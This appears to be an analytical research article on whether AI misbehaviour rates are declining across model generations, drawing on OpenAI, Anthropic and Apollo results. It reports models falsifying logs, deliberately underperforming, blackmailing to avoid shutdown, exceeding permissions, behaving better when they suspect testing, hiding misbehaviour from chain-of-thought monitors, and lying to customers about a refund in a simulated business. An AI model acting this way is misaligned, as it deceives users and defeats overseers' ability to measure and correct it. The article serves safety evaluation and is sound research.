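Tests that count actions, such as the honeypot test and the simulated office work, don't depend on how much a model's reasoning reveals. Astra improved on both, so less revealing reasoning can't be the only cause of its lower rates. It could still have behaved better because it expected to be checked.

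GPT-6 Sol is a useful comparison because it showed less awareness of being tested than Astra. On coding tasks that OpenAI ran with both models and GPT-5.6 Sol, this awareness appeared in 2.56% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, 4.76% of GPT-6 Sol's and 8.83% of Astra's. GPT-6 Sol received 36% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which any of the three showed awareness, the reduction was no smaller, at 37%, as was also the case with Astra.

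### How o3 learned to think about its graders

Comparing two released models can't cleanly separate the explanations, because the developer usually changes many things at once. An experiment with one known change is more informative. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 specifically against scheming, meaning covertly pursuing an aim the user does not share. The trained model took far fewer covert actions in their tests.

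But o3 also sometimes recognised the tests, writing sentences such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and OpenAI reports that this recognition affected how often the model misbehaved. So even when the intervention is known, a lower rate of covert action could come partly from better aims and partly from better recognition of tests.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced where this awareness came from. They examined versions of o3 from a stage of training meant only to improve its abilities, before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 recognised that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. On tests of ability, that share stayed at zero.

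In one example, the instructions prohibited o3 from using code for its calculations. It considered running code anyway, but complied after reasoning that whoever was monitoring the conversation would see it. A grader that looked only at the action would record good behaviour, but o3 might have acted differently if it had thought nobody could see the code.

More awareness did not reliably make o3 behave better, however. In one test, o3 answers a survey in private and is then asked to give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if its answers seem too power-seeking. During the same stage of training, o3 reasoned more and more about who might be checking the copy, but the rate at which it misbehaved did not change significantly overall. A model that often thinks about its graders is therefore not necessarily behaving well for their benefit.

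The later training, which included safety training, had very different effects on different tests:

| Test | Reasoning about oversight, before → after | Misbehaviour, before → after | Fold reduction in misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log of measurements | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% | 136× |
| Deliberately scoring badly to avoid losing abilities | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% | 0.2× |

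The same later training nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, while another became more than six times as common. We would not expect such large changes in opposite directions if o3's aims had improved in general.

The first row also shows why a fall in suspicious reasoning is ambiguous, because misbehaviour and reasoning about oversight fell together. Perhaps o3 had learned to report honestly and no longer had reason to think about being caught, or it still thought about being caught but no longer wrote it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not know which, and were working on ways to find out.

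The improvement in log falsification apparently did not carry over to o3's successor. Apollo Research ran a test of this kind on GPT-5, in which the model takes measurements and reports them to an auditor who could have its organisation shut down. Apollo also tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, a term that usually means a model without the normal safety training:

| Apollo's tests | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5, helpful-only |
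|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, average of 24 situations | 5.12% | 2.46% | 28.36% |
| False measurement, weakly worded goal | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| False measurement, strongly worded goal | 1% | 21% | 99% |

On average, GPT-5 took covert actions half as often as o3. But when the prompt strongly emphasised a goal ("nothing else matters"), GPT-5 falsified measurements in 21% of runs, compared with 1% for o3.

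Comparing GPT-5 with its helpful-only version suggests that safety training made it much more honest, but that the effect shrank under pressure. GPT-5's average rate of covert action was 11.5 times lower than the helpful-only version's. For false measurements, the difference was about 31-fold when the goal was weakly worded and less than 5-fold when it was strongly worded.

Apollo has proposed a more direct way to measure how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Researchers could edit the model's chain of thought partway through a run, inserting or removing the statement that it is being tested, and let the run continue. If misbehaviour rises when they remove the statement, some of the good behaviour depended on it. They could also make the same scenario more or less obviously a test.

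Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that developers could unintentionally select for concealment. A company detects misbehaviour in real use, turns it into a test and improves its models until they pass. Misbehaviour that occurs only when it is unlikely to be caught never becomes a test, so this process doesn't correct it. They also warn that training directly against reasoning about oversight might only teach a model to avoid detection.

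### When a specific fix carries over

A fix aimed at one kind of failure can still work in situations it was not designed for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), tested this for ten failures, including deception, hallucination, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty. They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 propose training methods, try them on small models and improve them over up to 48 hours.

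The agents worked on one failure at a time and tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks for it. For jailbreaks, for example, one benchmark hid the harmful request in a role-play, another reworded it and a third added a string of characters designed to defeat refusals. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

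According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. If a perfect score means no failures, the agents left 15% of the original failures and the humans left 80%, which are reductions of about 6.7-fold and 1.25-fold. The comparison is not quite fair to the humans, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the true effect.

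Chen and colleagues therefore checked the methods on tests the agents had not optimised for. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models did better on almost every failure in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation.

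When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This supports part of Greenblatt's argument, because a developer that trains against one detected fault and tests for the same fault can get a large reduction on that test with little improvement elsewhere. But it also shows that a targeted fix need not be superficial, since training against several forms of a failure can reduce forms that the developer never tested.

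The study does not show whether fixing one kind of failure reduces others, for example whether a model trained against deception also hacks fewer tasks. Most of the models were far smaller than Astra or Claude, and probably less able to recognise a test. Concealment is therefore a less likely explanation for their improvement, but the same methods might have different effects on a model that can tell when it is being tested.

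The June 2026 paper *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* reports that training models in generally beneficial traits, rather than against particular failures, also improved their behaviour outside the situations used in training. The trained models were harder to push towards harmful behaviour with hostile prompts or further training. If Astra's training worked this way, Kai Chen's claim that its improvements are general would be plausible.

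In an account of its work on long-running models, OpenAI writes that it turned failures from internal use into tests, and that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This suggests that Astra's result on the honeypot, which is also based on an incident, might reflect safer behaviour outside the test.

Outsiders could check this more easily if OpenAI reported its alignment results separately for familiar and unfamiliar tests. One of its jailbreak tests already allows such a split, because half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. If Astra resisted the familiar attacker much better than the unfamiliar one, part of its improvement would be specific to the attacks it had trained on. A similar split for deception and rule-breaking would show how far those improvements extend beyond the training, but not how Astra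 behaves when it expects nobody to check.

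## Do successive reductions form a steady decline, a plateau or one-off drops?

The published rates don't follow any of these patterns for long. The longest series based on a single test cover about four models, and most of them go up as well as down. Some of the largest reductions come right after a model that did worse than its predecessor. In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude's scores improved greatly during 2025 and less regularly in 2026.

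### Telling the patterns apart

The fold reductions from one model to the next show which pattern a series follows. They stay roughly constant in a steady decline and shrink towards 1 in a plateau. In a one-off drop, one of them is large and the others are close to 1. The rates in this table are invented:

| Pattern | Rates of four successive models | Fold reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 8%, 4%, 2%, 1% | 2×, 2×, 2× |
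| Plateau | 8%, 4%, 3%, 2.7% | 2×, 1.3×, 1.1× |
| One-off drop | 8%, 7.5%, 1.1%, 1% | 1.1×, 6.8×, 1.1× |

The steady decline and the one-off drop are each eightfold reductions, but they lead to different forecasts. If the decline is steady, the fifth model should have a rate of about 0.5%. If the drop was a one-off, the rate should stay near 1% until the developer finds another fix.

Three successive models allow only two generation-to-generation comparisons, which is rarely enough to identify the pattern. For example, a fivefold reduction followed by no change could be a plateau or a one-off drop.

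Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer runs 300 trials on each of three models and counts 24, 12 and 6 failures. Both reductions are twofold, which looks like a steady decline. To test whether the two reductions are really equal, we can divide the first by the second. The logarithm of the result has a standard error of approximately

√(1/a + 4/b + 1/c − 6/n),

where a, b and c are the three counts and n is the number of trials per model. Here it is 0.72, so the 95% confidence interval for the first reduction divided by the second runs from 0.24 to 4.1. If the total reduction is fourfold, the data are compatible with a fourfold drop followed by no change, and also with no change followed by a fourfold drop.

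The middle count has four times the weight of the others because the middle model's rate enters both reductions. If that model does badly in the test by chance, the first reduction looks too small and the second too large. Ten times as many trials would narrow the interval to between 0.64 and 1.6, ruling out a single fourfold drop.

### The longest series

The table collects the longest series for several kinds of misbehaviour. Each row uses one test throughout, except the first, which combines figures from two of OpenAI's cards.

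| Measure | Models, in order | Rates | Fold reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies in real use | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 4.8%, 2.1%, 7.7%, 1.6% | 2.3×, 0.3×, 4.8× |
| Wrong factual claims | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 1.1%, 1.5%, 0.8% | 0.7×, 1.9× |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 31.0, 23.6, 13.2, 11.4 | 1.3×, 1.8×, 1.2× |
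| Hateful content, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 11.4, 38.0, 17.8, 39.0 | 0.3×, 2.1×, 0.5× |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | 45%, 45%, 37.5%, 45% | 1.0×, 1.2×, 0.8× |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | 25%, 37.5%, 20%, 12.5% | 0.7×, 1.9×, 1.6× |

Williams and colleagues tracked nine kinds of disallowed content across these four models. Two became rarer with every new model, one became more common every time, and six rose at some steps and fell at others. Help with non-violent wrongdoing comes closest to a steady decline, but the smoothest of any nine series will usually resemble a trend.

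A large reduction after a bad model is weak evidence of a trend. Even if a rate only fluctuates around a constant level, a better model will usually follow a bad one, and the ratio between their rates can be large. Comparing each new model with the best earlier one avoids this problem. By that measure, GPT-5.2 reduced deception 1.3-fold, from GPT-5's 2.1% to 1.6%, rather than the 4.8-fold found by comparing it with the model just before it.

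A similar comparison for GPT-6 Astra would show whether it set a new low on each test or only reversed an increase seen in GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Claude's scores in automated audits

Anthropic has run a broad test of misbehaviour, called an automated behavioural audit, on many successive Claude models. An auditor model receives one of several hundred short instructions, each describing a situation to investigate, such as one in which the model under test is a shopping assistant on the dark web. The auditor plays the user, invents the results of any tools the model uses and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A second model then scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour in general and for more than twenty specific traits, such as deceiving the user.

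Anthropic shows the scores as bar charts and gives numbers for few of them. The table lists Anthropic's overall verdicts and two from other writers.

| Model | Released | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Much better than Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Over 60% lower score for misaligned behaviour than Opus 4.1 (more than 2.5×), and significantly lower than Haiku 4.5, the previous best |
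| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Comparable to Opus 4.5 |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview, better than all other earlier Claude models |
| Opus 5 | After Mythos 5 | Better again |

The verdict on Sonnet 4.5 comes from Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Anthropic's (2026) verdict on Mythos 5 covers its alignment tests in general. The verdict on Opus 5 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 5*, where he stresses that a higher score on automated tests does not make it the best-aligned model.

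These results fit a large improvement in 2025 followed by smaller, less regular ones. Without numbers for the later models, it is unclear whether progress has reached a plateau or only slowed. The 2.5-fold reduction would also be smaller if measured against the best earlier model, because Haiku 4.5 had already improved on Opus 4.1.

A "comparable" overall score can include both improvements and declines. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests less often than earlier Claude models. It was slightly more likely than Opus 4.5 to leak an employer's confidential documents when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing. It may have been slightly worse on deception and sabotage and slightly better on self-preservation, but these differences were within the margin of error. Outside the audit, it was better at completing a suspicious side task without alerting automated monitors.

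The changes from Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models to Opus 5 were also uneven. According to Mowshowitz's review, Opus 5 compromised safety research in 0.1% of cases in one test, compared with 13.6% for a Mythos model. However, its hallucinations on factual questions increased slightly.

### Why the audit results can't be chained

Multiplying the reductions from successive cards would not give Claude's total improvement since Opus 4, because Anthropic revises the audit with every generation. The Opus 4.5 audit used about 600 instructions, with Sonnet 4.5 as both auditor and scorer. The Opus 4.6 audit used about 770, with a version of Opus 4.5 without the usual safety training as both auditor and scorer. Anthropic also gave the auditor a library of real internal transcripts to make its scenarios more convincing.

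Changing the test can change the ratio between two models' scores as well as the scores themselves. Suppose model A scores 8 and model B scores 2 on an old audit, a fourfold reduction. On a harder new audit, B scores 10 and its successor C scores 5, a twofold reduction. Multiplying the two reductions gives an eightfold reduction from A to C. But if A would have scored 20 on the new audit, the reduction from A to C on that audit is only fourfold.

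Anthropic reruns older models whenever it revises the audit, but even comparisons within one card aren't perfectly like-for-like. For many of the criteria used to score Opus 4.6, Anthropic told the scorer to ignore behaviour that occurred after the auditor had written the start of the model's reply. It did so because users could write the start of earlier models' replies but can't do this with Opus 4.6. That makes sense for estimating the risk to the public, but it gave Opus 4.6 a small advantage over Opus 4.5.

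The scores also combine how often a model misbehaves with how badly, so a 60% fall in a score doesn't mean 60% fewer incidents. Anthropic points out that a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time could score about the same as one that always helps to ruin a friend's birthday party.

The improvement in 2025 probably isn't due to models recognizing when they are being tested. Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.5's internal signals that it is being tested, and estimated from the results that if the model were much less aware of testing, it would behave only slightly worse, and still much better than Opus 4.1.

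Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored the same, but it is harder to be sure that nothing changed between them. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when AISI showed each model two conversations and asked which was the test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 72%. If Opus 4.6 recognised more tests without mentioning it, it could be slightly more prone to misbehave than Opus 4.5 and still get the same score.

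### Adjusting for time

The same reduction per generation can mean very different declines per year, because a generation can last six weeks or nine months. A rate that halves with each generation falls about 400-fold in a year if generations last six weeks, and 2.5-fold if they last nine months.

The halving time puts them on one scale. It is the time between two releases multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the logarithm of the fold reduction:

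| Models | Measure | Time between releases | Fold reduction | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 → GPT-5 | Deception in real use | 4 months | 2.3× | 3.3 months |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | Deception in real use | 1 month | 4.8× | 2 weeks |
| o3 → GPT-5.2 | Deception in real use | 8 months | 3× | 5 months |
| Opus 4.1 → Opus 4.5 | Audit score | 3½ months | over 2.5× | under 2.7 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Deception in coding | 2 months | 4× | 1 month |

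The two-week halving time is implausibly short as a rate of progress because it reflects GPT-5.2's recovery from the increase in GPT-5.1. The five-month halving time measured from o3 is a better guide. The reduction from Sol to Astra was probably also exceptional, since deception in coding would fall about 4,000-fold in a year if it kept falling fourfold every two months. The GPT-6.2 models did not improve much further, which is consistent with this.

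Time between releases is an imperfect measure, because developers may have worked on a new training method for a year before releasing the first model that uses it.

### False plateaus and false declines

A grader's false alarms can make a steady decline look like a plateau. Suppose the true rate falls fourfold with every model, but the grader always adds 0.5 percentage points of false alarms:

| Model | True rate | Reported rate | True reduction | Reported reduction | Share of flags that are false |
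|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 4.5% | | | 11% |
| Second | 1% | 1.5% | 4× | 3× | 33% |
| Third | 0.25% | 0.75% | 4× | 2× | 67% |
| Fourth | 0.06% | 0.56% | 4× | 1.3× | 89% |

The reported reductions shrink towards 1 although progress has not slowed. However good the models become, the reported rate can't fall below 0.5%.

The last column shows how a developer could detect this. If people read a sample of each model's flagged replies and the share of false alarms keeps rising from one model to the next, the plateau comes at least partly from the grader. The developer can then subtract the false alarms, but must know their rate precisely. If it only knows that the rate is between 0.4% and 0.6%, the reduction from the second model to the third could be anywhere from 3.1× to 6×.

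Missed failures can make a constant failure rate look like a steady decline. Suppose three successive models all misbehave in 5% of tasks, but each hides it better than the last, so the monitor catches 80%, 40% and 20% of cases. The reported rates would be 4%, 2% and 1%. This is a realistic concern for any series based on reading the chain of thought, because OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did.

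### Models that never come out

Developers usually publish results only for models they release. If they hold back models that turn out worse, the published series looks better than one covering every model they trained.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The GPT-6.2 models, released later, had results similar to GPT-6 Astra's.

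Suppose, using invented rates, that Sol exceeds its permissions in 20% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra in 4%, GPT-6.1 in 10% and GPT-6.2 in 4%. Without GPT-6.1's rate, outsiders see what looks like a one-off fivefold drop followed by stability. The full record is a fivefold drop, a 2.5-fold rise and a 2.5-fold drop, which would suggest that the developer's methods do not reliably keep misbehaviour low and that testing before release caught the failure.

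Users benefit from this kind of selection because they never get the worse model. It makes the published series misleading mainly for predicting how the next model will turn out, or for judging the risk inside the company, where employees may use a model before its release. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before internal use of Astra and similar models.

Selection also happens within a single model's training. According to Leike, early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, and Anthropic corrected most of it before release.

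Choosing among candidates can even make a model look improved when it isn't. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 4%, tests each in 300 trials and releases the one with the fewest failures. That version will have about 8 failures on average instead of 12. If the developer publishes the results of that same test, it will report a failure rate of about 2.7%, an apparent 1.5-fold reduction due entirely to luck. Retesting the chosen version would remove the effect.

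### Retired tests and new faults

Developers usually replace a test once nearly every model passes it. Anthropic introduced several new safeguard tests with Opus 4.6 because the older ones were approaching this point. In his review of Opus 5, Mowshowitz describes an overconfidence test that is also near this point. He suspects the test is flawed, because users had reported that Opus 5 makes confident claims it can't support.

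Replacing tests can make a steady improvement in overall behaviour look like a mixture of plateaus and one-off drops. Developers retire the tests on which models have improved most, which leaves those where progress has been slow and shrinks the average reduction. They also add tests for faults they have just discovered. The next model's training often addresses those faults, so the new tests tend to show a large drop at first.

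One remedy would be to keep some prompts and a grader unchanged and use them to test every model, even after the results stop being interesting. Another would be to run the old and new versions of a test side by side on several models to see whether their ratios agree.

New kinds of misbehaviour are a bigger difficulty, since a series for a particular fault only begins once somebody has noticed it. Suppose each generation introduces one new fault, which affects 4% of tasks, and the developer then reduces it tenfold with every later model:

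| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Fault B | 0% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Fault C | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Total | 4% | 4.4% | 4.44% |

Every series that the developer can publish shows a tenfold reduction, yet the third model misbehaves slightly more often than the first.

Deception can appear in a new form or setting after it has fallen or held steady elsewhere. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, after OpenAI had reduced the kinds of deception it found in o3. Opus 4.6 matched Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's audit but behaved worse in a simulated vending-machine business run by Andon Labs, an outside testing company. It tried to fix prices with competitors, lied to suppliers and told a customer she would get a $3.50 refund that it had not sent. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 did such things more often than earlier models.

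Its instructions may have encouraged this, because they told the model to do what it takes to maximise profits and that only its bank balance would count. Anthropic warned developers to be more careful with such wording than with earlier models. If Opus 4.6 responds more strongly than its predecessors to a single-minded goal, the difference could easily not show up in an average over hundreds of other situations.

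### Leike, Barak and Greenblatt on the trend

In January 2026 Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that alignment increasingly looks solvable, though it isn't solved. A year earlier he had been worried because developers were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and the first models trained this way behaved badly. Sonnet 3.7 cheated on tests, o3 lied often, and most early models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

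His main evidence that the problem is manageable is that audit scores improved from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 and then to Opus 4.5, all within six months. He adds that OpenAI's and Google's models improved over about the same period, and that GPT-5.2 was on a par with Opus 4.5.

Leike also describes a clear one-off drop. Anthropic created training data and reward signals aimed at "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmail and similar acts by models working on their own. He writes that the rate was "essentially 0" from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, and concludes that simple interventions work very well. This supports a forecast that developers can fix the faults they find, but not necessarily one that misbehaviour will keep falling at a steady rate.

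In the next audit after Leike's essay, Opus 4.6 scored about the same overall as Opus 4.5. That one result doesn't refute him, and later Claude models did better. His own doubts are about models whose work people can no longer understand. Developers would then have to improve a score without being able to check what it measures, which Leike considers an unsolved problem.

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, drew alignment as a rising line in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026). The graphs show his intuitions rather than data. He thinks models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough for the higher stakes of the work they are given. Dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to attack remain unsolved.

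Harm can rise even as the failure rate falls. If a model fails a third as often as its predecessor but people give it five times as much consequential work, the number of harmful failures rises by about two thirds. A steady decline at the present pace would therefore not reassure Barak, who wants a steeper one.

Barak also explains why progress hasn't stalled. Models now do work that people can't reliably supervise, so training based on human judgements might have stopped improving them. Developers avoided this by using models to monitor other models, which works because the models have not shown much scheming or collusion. If they began to scheme or collude more, he writes, it would be hard even to measure how aligned they are.

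Ryan Greenblatt disagrees about the direction. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, he guesses that Astra is more aligned than Sol but that misalignment has increased over time. For comparison with Barak's view, he drew his own graph of OpenAI's models, using values he called "rough guesses". It plots misalignment against a general capability index instead of release dates, which avoids distortion from unequal gaps between releases. It also includes a line for the level of alignment needed, which he describes as ill-defined.

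A model can improve on its predecessor even if the longer trend is worsening. GPT-5.2's lower deception rate than GPT-5.1's, reported above, is therefore compatible with a trend in either direction. Greenblatt's and Barak's graphs can't settle which way the trend is going, because neither is a measurement.

They disagree largely about how much misbehaviour the tests miss. Leike and Barak give considerable weight to the misbehaviour developers can observe, though both say their methods are imperfect. Greenblatt suspects that training often removes the faults a developer can detect but leaves the underlying motives in place. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a similar pattern, in which developers fix an easy problem, build a more intelligent model and then meet a new problem at that level. In the example with faults A, B and C, they could all draw different conclusions from the same figures,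 depending on whether they followed the individual faults or the total.

Greenblatt does not think the trend is fixed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his view that the existential risk from misaligned AI depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. He believes international coordination and much greater investment in safety could lower it to 7%.
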